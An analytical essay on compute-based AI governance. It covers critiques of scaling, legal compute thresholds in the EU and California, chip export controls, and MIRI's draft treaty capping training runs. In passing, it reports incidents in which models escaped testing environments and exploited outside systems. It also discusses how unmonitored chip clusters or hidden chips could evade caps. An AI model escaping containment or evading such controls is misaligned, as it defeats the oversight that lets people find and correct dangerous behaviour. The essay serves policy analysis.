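Rich Sutton has a different complaint, that language models imitate what people have written and don't learn from the results of what they do. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton proposed agents that would learn from their own actions over a long lifetime. Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, instead of from human raters.

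Sutton has worked since the 1980s on a way to do this, temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from situation s. After each action it moves to a new situation s′, receives a reward r, and updates the old estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's earlier estimate of future reward and a new estimate based on what happened next. The step size α controls how much this difference changes the estimate, and γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A chess program using this rule can learn from a bad move as soon as its estimate of the position drops, before it loses the game.

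Learning from experience would not necessarily take less compute. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", expects the winning methods to be those that can use more compute, and an agent has to run for a long time to gather experience. If the approach worked, developers would probably reallocate compute rather than use less of it. Sutton also wants agents to keep learning after release, so there would never be a final figure for their training compute.

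### Chollet, program synthesis and very small networks

François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), first published in 2019, is the best-known test of whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Larger models made slow progress for years, and the best score was only 33% in early 2024.

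Chollet favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces all the examples, such as "find the largest shape and reflect it". Checking one program takes little compute, but there are too many to check them all. A hundred building blocks can form 10²⁰ ten-step programs, the same combinatorial explosion that Newell and Simon faced. Chollet proposes having a neural network suggest which programs to try first, and he has founded a company, Ndea, to develop the idea.

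ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run contests on these puzzles, gave one of its 2025 awards to SOAR, which improves a language model by training it on its own searches for programs. SOAR reached up to 52% on the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, but it starts from a pretrained language model, so most of the compute had already been used in pretraining. CompressARC, another winner, uses no pretraining. It trains a new network on each puzzle and solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1, but only about 4% of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

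The small networks that attracted the most attention came from outside this group. In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters in two modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, and Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Training the model and running it on all 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles cost $148.50.

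ARC Prize then changed parts of HRM to see which ones affected its score. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points, so the two-module design that gave HRM its name contributed little. Most of the gain came from a loop in which the network feeds its answer back in and revises it. Allowing one revision added 13 points. The researchers also retrained HRM on the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, using their worked examples but not their answers. It still scored 31%, so it was mostly learning each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples. HRM also identifies every puzzle by a code and can only work on puzzles whose codes were in its training data.

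Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified and improved the idea in *Less is More* (2025). The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It holds the question, a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It revises the notes several times, then the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 improvement steps. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than many language models with more than ten thousand times as many parameters. It solved 87% of a set of very hard sudokus, compared with HRM's 55%. Doubling the number of layers lowered the sudoku score to 79.5%, perhaps because a bigger network more easily memorises a training set of only 1,000 puzzles.

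Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that part of TRM's score comes from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. Work on these networks has continued, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) cites about a dozen follow-ups. But large models have overtaken them on ARC-AGI, the test that made them famous. *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, an unsigned online book, puts frontier language models at 70% to 80% on ARC-AGI-2 and the small networks still in single digits.

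### What other researchers expect

Supporters of these alternatives often cite a survey by the main scientific society for AI. Among those who answered the question, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The survey, AAAI (2025), had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and the share answering each ranged from 31% for AI with a physical body to slightly over 55% for reasoning. People with strong views on AGI may well have been more likely to answer the questions about it.

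The wording is also a problem. "Current approaches" could mean pretraining alone, or it could include reinforcement learning and long reasoning before answering, which were spreading while the panel did its work between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that AGI has no agreed definition or test. A respondent could also give a pessimistic answer and still expect scaled models to be dangerous well before they were general. In the section on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons at human level. Few people at the leading companies would have agreed, and the models of 2026 suggest that this view was too pessimistic about neural networks.

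Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he helped to start the scaling era, first with AlexNet and then at OpenAI. In a podcast interview in November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said that the field was now returning to research. Text for pretraining is finite, and models generalise much worse than people, who can learn to drive in hours. His company, Safe Superintelligence, would benefit if new ideas started to matter more than size. He still expected the new research to happen on very big computers, and did not predict that compute would stop mattering.

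### The case against a cheap successor

Scaled models have kept succeeding at tasks that critics expected to require a different approach. In 2026, large pretrained models with reinforcement learning solved famous open problems in mathematics. One of OpenAI's systems proved a long-sought result in Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version. This suggests that either these networks can do more than recombine familiar patterns, or recombining patterns can take a system much further than the critics supposed.

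The small-model results are evidence against a low-compute general method. TRM can't hold a conversation, write a program or solve a puzzle whose identifying code wasn't in its training data. Low-compute methods for narrow tasks have existed since XCON, and none of them has become a general one. Large developers also have a strong incentive to look for such a method, since it would save them billions. They can test far more ideas than a small team can, and could adopt a published discovery within months.

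A new method might make large amounts of compute more valuable. In the equation S = k × ln F + b, which relates a capability score S to training compute F, a new method could raise b, which would add the same amount to the score at every level of compute, or k, which would make extra compute add more. If k became ten times larger, multiplying compute by ten would raise the score as much as multiplying it by ten billion does now.

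### Stalling, succession and cost

Critics of scaling often fail to separate three claims: that current methods will stall, that another approach will succeed, and that that approach will need less compute. The people discussed here agree mainly on the first.

| | Will current methods stall before AGI? | What would succeed? | Would it need less compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Yes | A brain-like learning algorithm | Yes, far less |
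| LeCun | Yes | World models | Less data, but the company has raised over $1 billion |
| Sutton | Yes | Agents that learn from experience | Probably not |
| Chollet | Yes, without a way to search for programs | Program search guided by neural networks | Probably, for learning a new task |
| Sutskever | Scaling alone will bring smaller returns | New ideas, not yet specified | No |

Plenty of opinion but little measurement supports the first claim, and so far progress has sped up. Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject, though, because a computer can check each proof, which provides a clear reward. Success there is weaker evidence about tasks with slow or ambiguous feedback, or about learning continuously from new experience. Progress could also slow simply because companies can no longer afford to increase compute as quickly.

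The second claim doesn't depend on the first, since a new method can overtake one that is still improving. The history of the field and the example of the brain suggest that better methods exist, but neither shows when anyone will find them.

Only the third claim would threaten every strategy that relies on counting compute, and the survey did not cover it. If the survey's 76% is treated as the probability of a stall, another approach has a 50% chance of then succeeding within ten years, and that approach has a one-in-five chance of lowering compute, based on the history of past changes, the probability of all three is about 8%. The 50% is invented, but the example shows that agreeing with the survey implies little about whether a low-compute successor will arrive.

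The brain estimate is the best evidence for the third claim, but it can't show that anyone will find the method. TRM and the JEPA encoder are real systems that use far less compute, each on one narrow kind of task. They are most relevant to dangerous capabilities that resemble a puzzle, with a fixed format, plenty of practice examples and an automatic way to check the answer. Some kinds of computer hacking may fit that description, but planning and carrying out a long attack in the physical world does not.

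## Legal duties triggered by training compute

The main attraction of attaching legal duties to a number of FLOP is that developers can calculate the figure before they start training. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, a planned model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so before there is a model to test, the developer knows that the extra duties will apply.

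### What the laws count and require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities whatever its training compute. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Act doesn't define a general-purpose model very precisely and officials, who can't examine every candidate, need a simple cutoff.

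Whether the law covers a model can depend on which compute counts. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining, 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁴ on generating synthetic training data. If only pretraining counts, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, the model is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An explanatory passage in the Act includes all three, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

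Even a full count of training compute can understate what the later stages contribute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning added little to total compute at the time.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a higher threshold. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in September 2025, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, and counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

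The idea behind California's SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state has some power to check. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They differ in details such as reporting deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is.

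California's legislators narrowed SB 53 considerably before passing it. To satisfy opponents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the state Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation, which an earlier Assembly analysis had described as a way to keep up with the technology. California can therefore change its compute threshold only by passing another law, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold on its own.

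### The case for a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler consider compute only a crude proxy for risk, but they defend the threshold as a first filter. Regulators can use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, and companies must then spend money on understanding those models. A law could also require precautions above the threshold from the start, as long as developers could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

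As a trigger for legal duties, training compute has several advantages over more informative measures of risk, such as capability tests. A developer can't easily avoid the duties by using less compute, because that generally produces a weaker model. A cloud provider can check how much compute was used without seeing the developer's methods. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts most companies that couldn't afford the paperwork. Capability tests are expensive, and nobody can run them until a model exists.

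In 2024, Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler thought this criticism overlooked the purpose of compute thresholds as a first filter. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually.

Calling the threshold a filter answers the objection that it catches harmless models, but not the objection that it misses dangerous ones. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold pays for some unnecessary tests, and regulators soon learn that the model is harmless, but a dangerous model below the threshold gets no closer look, so the mistake may go unnoticed. The defence works as long as almost every dangerous model is above the threshold. Heim and Koessler partly address this problem by leaving specialised low-compute systems, such as biological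 design tools, to other laws, but that doesn't help with a highly capable general-purpose model trained with little compute.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Examples include Anthropic's 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP, some of which advanced the frontier. Kaplan, who disclosed their compute in December, added that many used considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Another user replied that the statement doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

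On these figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not frontier models under California's definition. SB 53 still applies to Anthropic if it has trained any model above the compute threshold. But the main duties concern only frontier models, so a company could publish a full safety report on its largest model and have no duties for a smaller one that was almost as capable. A company that kept all its models just below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however high its revenue.

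The first clear gap appeared at one of the largest developers, with models at the frontier. California's legislators had expected a different gap. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

Ordinary progress in methods is enough to explain it. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 would match one trained with 1.4 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP using the methods of late 2023, when Biden signed the order. At that rate, a fixed threshold becomes obsolete within about three years. Heim and Koessler were therefore right that the link would weaken gradually, and Hooker was right that the number would soon be out of date. Neither side had given a date, so the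 result doesn't clearly favor either.

Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute, which is more awkward for the threshold's defenders. A regulator relying on public estimates would have believed that the threshold covered models that were below it. Developers' reports could correct such mistakes, but developers whose models fall below the threshold have no duty to report.

California may come to rely less on the threshold. In November 2026 the state released a review called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the review's recommendations, which include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The summary refers to dozens of recent incidents in which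 models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could do the same, and a reporting duty limited to frontier models would not cover it. Standards for all companies would cover it, but the state would then need another way to keep the burden on small developers reasonable.

### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

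Anthropic had meanwhile proposed a lower federal threshold. Its draft bill, leaked in October 2026, treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said the draft put Anthropic's published policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices.

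David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he added on 30 November that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs much more easily than small ones.

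The largest models used a hundred times as much training compute as a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but based on Anthropic's disclosure, some Claude models that advanced the frontier may have used only five to ten times as much. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP to spare startups would also exempt those models.

Sacks's claim about the future is better supported. If an H100 chip runs at 40% of its full speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. If compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, the cost falls below $2 million in five years. But most startups build on somebody else's model and never train a large one, so "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration unless the bill also covers companies that adapt existing models.

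A revenue test like California's would answer much of the objection about cost, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, which a lower threshold is partly meant to cover. The case for such an exemption depends on the duty. Telling a regulator that a model exists costs very little, and it is hard to see why a company that can spend $14 million on training should be excused from it. Independent testing at every stage of development would cost much more, so exempting small companies from it is easier to justify.

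The number was not the only point of dispute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates also thought the draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it.

### Capability gained outside the base model

Lowering the compute threshold doesn't help when a model becomes more capable after its developer has finished counting training compute. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains" and classify them by source.

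Inference gain comes from using more compute to answer. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Another technique let a four-billion-parameter model perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Anyone who can download a model can try this without changing its training compute.

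Systems gain is the added capability that comes from the software around a model, such as tools, carefully designed instructions, or several copies working together. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. In autumn 2025, a group backed by the Chinese state built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Building such a system takes some skill, but copying a known design costs almost nothing.

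Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as pretraining with a thousand times more compute would have. They admit the effect is very hard to estimate, because access to such assets is restricted.

A law could count the compute used for reinforcement learning in the total, as the EU and California already do. Counting gains made after training would be much harder. A model has one training history, but users can run it with any amount of inference and put any software around it, so the developer has no single figure to report. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking instead what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. This is a better question, but a regulator can ask it only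 after choosing a model to examine.

Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit from rules that shift some responsibility from developers to cloud providers and users. But they don't propose abandoning rules for models, and their examples come from several companies.

Caputo reached a similar conclusion in 2025. The AI Act regulates "models", he argued, while more of the risk may come from systems and agents built on them. The Act also works best when officials can keep track of a few leading companies, which gets harder if many more can reach the frontier by different routes. Caputo started from the premise that pretraining might be approaching a limit because developers were running out of good text. That premise now looks doubtful, but his legal point does not depend on it. Companies did turn to reasoning, as he expected, but pretraining kept improving too,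 and the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 continued to fall.

### More models above the line

Efficient models go unexamined below a fixed threshold, but growing budgets push more models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Most training compute goes to very large models, and in 2023 those within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of it.

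| Threshold | Released models, April 2025 | Median projection | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 by end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 by end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | – | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

The number of models above either fixed compute threshold grows faster each year. A regulator who planned for the two models above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025 would face about forty times as many by the end of 2028, many of them no longer remarkable. A more capable model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still be exempt from duties that begin at 10²⁶.

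These projections are rough. The database behind them lists only notable models, so the counts are too low, especially for smaller models. It also includes some models that the EU might not regulate, such as those available only in China. The bigger problem may be that outsiders estimated many of its compute figures. If they overestimated other companies' training compute as they did Anthropic's, fewer models are above these thresholds than the table shows. Regulators would then have less unnecessary work, but more of the capable models would fall below the threshold.

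### Repairing the threshold

The simplest repair is to lower the line. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ roughly doubles the projected number of models in 2028, from 81 to 165, which is a modest price for a tenfold cut. But the benefit doesn't last. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a tenfold cut compensates for

ln 10 / ln g

years of progress, or 2.1 years at g = 3 and 1.3 years at g = 6. To cover in late 2026 every model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023, the line would already have to be at 3.7 × 10²⁴ or lower.

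Lowering the threshold that far isn't necessarily right. Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold might also be raised if experience shows that models near it pose little risk, or if society gets better at defending itself. The original 10²⁶ was a guess about future models, so there is no strong reason to preserve the exact level of capability it corresponded to.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run would keep the workload steady, at about 15 new models a year in Kumar and Manning's projection. But the threshold would become worse at catching dangers that appear at a fixed level of capability. If the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP and grows fourfold in a year, a threshold set at a tenth of it rises from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 6 in the same year, so the ratio of the threshold to that compute grows 12- to 24-fold.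 One company's enormous training run could also release its competitors from their duties without making their models any safer.

A compute threshold set relative to the largest training run makes more sense if the main danger comes from whoever has the strongest AI. Even then, it works only if the strongest models use the most compute, and regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies don't usually publish.

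Regular revision is more flexible, since officials can change both the threshold and what it measures, but it has to be fast. The European Commission could keep up with efficiency gains if it chose to. California's legislature would have to reopen the political debate each time, and companies would lobby over every tenfold change.

Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with a second test, such as a capability evaluation or the number of users. A model would face scrutiny if it met either condition. Counting users takes little effort and would have covered widely used Claude models below 10²⁶, but only after their release. It would also miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally. Capability evaluations would catch more, but would require testing more models.

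### Thresholds under each kind of shift

If efficiency improves steadily, a compute threshold can remain useful as a first filter, provided officials revise it about once a year and use it only to decide which developers to question. The EU's rule is better suited to this than California's because its threshold is lower and the Commission can change it. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations has already failed to cover some frontier models, so it is hard to defend as the only test of whether the law applies.

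Reallocating compute weakens training-compute thresholds more. Counting compute from every stage of training would account for the move toward reinforcement learning, if developers report it honestly, but would miss gains from inference compute or outside software. Lowering the threshold would be a crude way to cover those gains, since it would bring in many weak models to catch the few that somebody might greatly improve. A threshold could still identify most of the base models worth watching, but the duties would have to continue after release because a test before release can't cover everything that users will do with a model.

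In a low-compute paradigm, no compute threshold works. Training on a single consumer graphics card would reach a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP in about four months, so the threshold would apply to students and hobbyists as well as companies and would be very hard to enforce. A dangerous model might also need less compute than that. The European Commission could still designate such a model based on its capabilities, but only if someone told the Commission that the model existed.

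## Chip controls and caps on training

A legal threshold can require a developer to report or test a model, but it doesn't stop anyone from building one. Governments that want to prevent some training have to control chips. In most plans, they track chips from the few factories that make them, keep them in large data centres at known locations, and then restrict or check what those data centres do. Each step depends on the ones before it, because inspectors can't check a data centre they haven't found, and they won't find them all if chips disappear on the way from the factory.

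All of this relies on the need assumption, which is that creating a dangerous capability takes a lot of compute. Suppose the world had ten million AI chips and sixteen were enough to build a dangerous system. If a government tracked 99% of the chips, the remaining 100,000 would still be enough for more than 6,000 such projects.

### American export controls

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in other countries. A rule issued in November 2026 is meant to close that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Sales of the chips to Indonesia,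 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the export-control agency that issued the rule, says the rule brings limits on remote access into line with limits on physical shipments.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, drew attention to the problem. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, and that Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia went on elsewhere. The Senate is considering a bill that would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips, so the United States, the country with the most influence over the supply chain, has not yet completed the first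 step of tracking them. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on somebody being able to verify where a chip goes after its sale, but provide no way to do it.

Export controls aim to limit a rival's total compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage over China in total compute at about nine to one and argues that this matters more than a research lead of a few months. Steady efficiency gains leave the ratio unchanged if both countries learn of the new methods. China could match present American capabilities in about a year if efficiency improved sixfold a year and compute per dollar 1.5-fold, but American companies would have advanced further by then. The compute advantage would matter much less if a new method worked about as well on a thousand chips as on a million.

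### A draft agreement to cap training

The most detailed plan for a cap comes from MIRI, whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. People could keep using existing models. The halt could last for decades, until researchers learned to build such systems safely.

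| What the agreement limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips outside monitored sites | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must move to declared facilities |
| New training runs | 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval and may use only listed methods |
| Further training of existing models | 10²³ FLOP | Larger runs are forbidden |
| New training runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | Larger runs are forbidden |

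An H100-equivalent is any hardware as fast as one H100 chip, so the rule doesn't depend on a particular product. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Enforcing their own limit therefore requires searches that may not succeed.

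American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, in writing and on site, any training run above 10²² FLOP. The coalition would control exports to countries that stayed outside, and could use sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt a project that refused to stop. On-site inspectors are necessary because chips can't yet report their own use reliably. Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

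The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what some developers were already using, to allow for improvements in training methods. Training DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time, took about three times the cap. Other proposals leave less room for such improvements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that include a ban set the threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Efficiency gains would make up that thousandfold difference in 6.3 years at threefold a year, or 3.9 years at sixfold.

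### How long a cap lasts

A cap loses its effect when people can train a dangerous model on chips that nobody monitors. An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the 16-bit precision that the agreement uses as its standard. Suppose the chips run at 40% of that speed. In one year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the largest unmonitored cluster would perform

16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

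If a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, this is too little by a factor of 500. With the requirement falling by a factor of g each year, the cluster can do the job in a year-long run after

t = ln 500 / ln g

years. The table applies the same calculation to the two limits on new training runs, using the range of efficiency gains from threefold to sixtyfold in *The Closing Window*.

| When 10²⁶ FLOP falls to | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
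|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the cap on new training | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 × 10²³, a year on 16 H100s | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²², the start of monitoring | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

At threefold progress, a developer could legally train the dangerous model after 4.2 years unless inspectors noticed the danger and refused permission. After 5.7 years, a group with sixteen chips could begin training it illegally without being inspected, and would finish a year later. Tamper-resistant meters would take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and deploy widely, so they might be in place only after small clusters had become dangerous.

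These times depend on several guesses. Nobody knows whether the first dangerous capability will need 10²⁶ FLOP, and a tenfold error in that figure would change the 5.7-year estimate by 2.1 years. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of full speed, as Scher and colleagues do, shortens the estimate to 4.8 years. But many of the best methods help less at small scale. If yearly gains slowed from sixfold to twofold as the compute requirement fell, the wait could be 5.7 years instead of the 3.5 that constant sixfold progress implies.

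Algorithmic progress may also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would take 1.8 years off the estimate that assumes threefold progress per year, with little or no warning. Groups could also gain time by hiding chips or spreading one training run over several small sites.

The most important assumption is that training methods keep improving at today's rate while the cap is in force. Most research on these methods happens at companies that the cap would stop from applying the results to larger models, so some of them would presumably do less of it. But research into more compute-efficient training would become more valuable to anyone trying to get the most out of 10²⁴ FLOP.

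Governments could respond by lowering the limits each year. To offset threefold annual progress, they would have to cut the largest permitted cluster from sixteen chips to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. At sixfold progress, they would reach one chip in about a year and a half.

### Why efficiency gains are hard to reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Subversion of chip monitoring counts as reversible, because inspectors can switch to stricter methods or have the chips turned off. Losing track of existing chips is rated difficult to reverse. Continued efficiency gains are rated "almost impossible" to reverse, as are new paradigms, which Barnett groups with heavier use of inference.

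Chips wear out and governments can seize them, but a training method may fit in a few pages, and no law can make it secret again once thousands of people have read it. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that these secrets are hard to protect even within companies because they are often small pieces of knowledge. If a government waits until a method that needs little compute exists, it can only try to control everyone who might use it.

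Officials would get more warning of steady gains than of a new paradigm. With steady gains, they can test models trained just below the cap and watch them improve, as the draft agreement provides. A new paradigm might not appear in those tests, because its inventors wouldn't need a training run large enough to require approval. Barnett calls a new paradigm more speculative than ordinary efficiency gains, and the history of the field supports that judgement.

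### Running a dangerous model

Restraint gets much harder once somebody has trained a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights (learned parameters) of the largest open models take up around one terabyte. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, has a total of 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size would fit with little room to spare.

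Deleting the model wouldn't be enough either, because a company that deleted every copy might have no way to prove it to a foreign government. Training involves many copies of the weights on different chips, and developers also save intermediate versions. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference indefinitely, either by looking for forbidden work, such as designing a pathogen, or by making chips run only approved models. Both methods would have to cover even very small clusters. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop training before anyone builds a dangerous model, which by Barnett's definition includes one that can automate enough AI research to produce a harmful successor.

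Reallocated compute makes this problem worse. If a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons for a very long time, large clusters may still be necessary, and inspectors already watch those. But if a modest amount of extra training or inference is enough, unmonitored clusters could supply it. This leaves a gap in the draft agreement, which forbids adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model. On Scher and colleagues' own assumptions about speed, sixteen H100s could do that much in 73 days. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less fully than pretraining, so it might take longer, but probably not long enough to make the limit secure. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

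### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, since better methods would eventually make a cap on compute ineffective. The agreement would cover research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and forbid the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The agreement could also extend to other paradigms, including brain-inspired AI and symbolic AI, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

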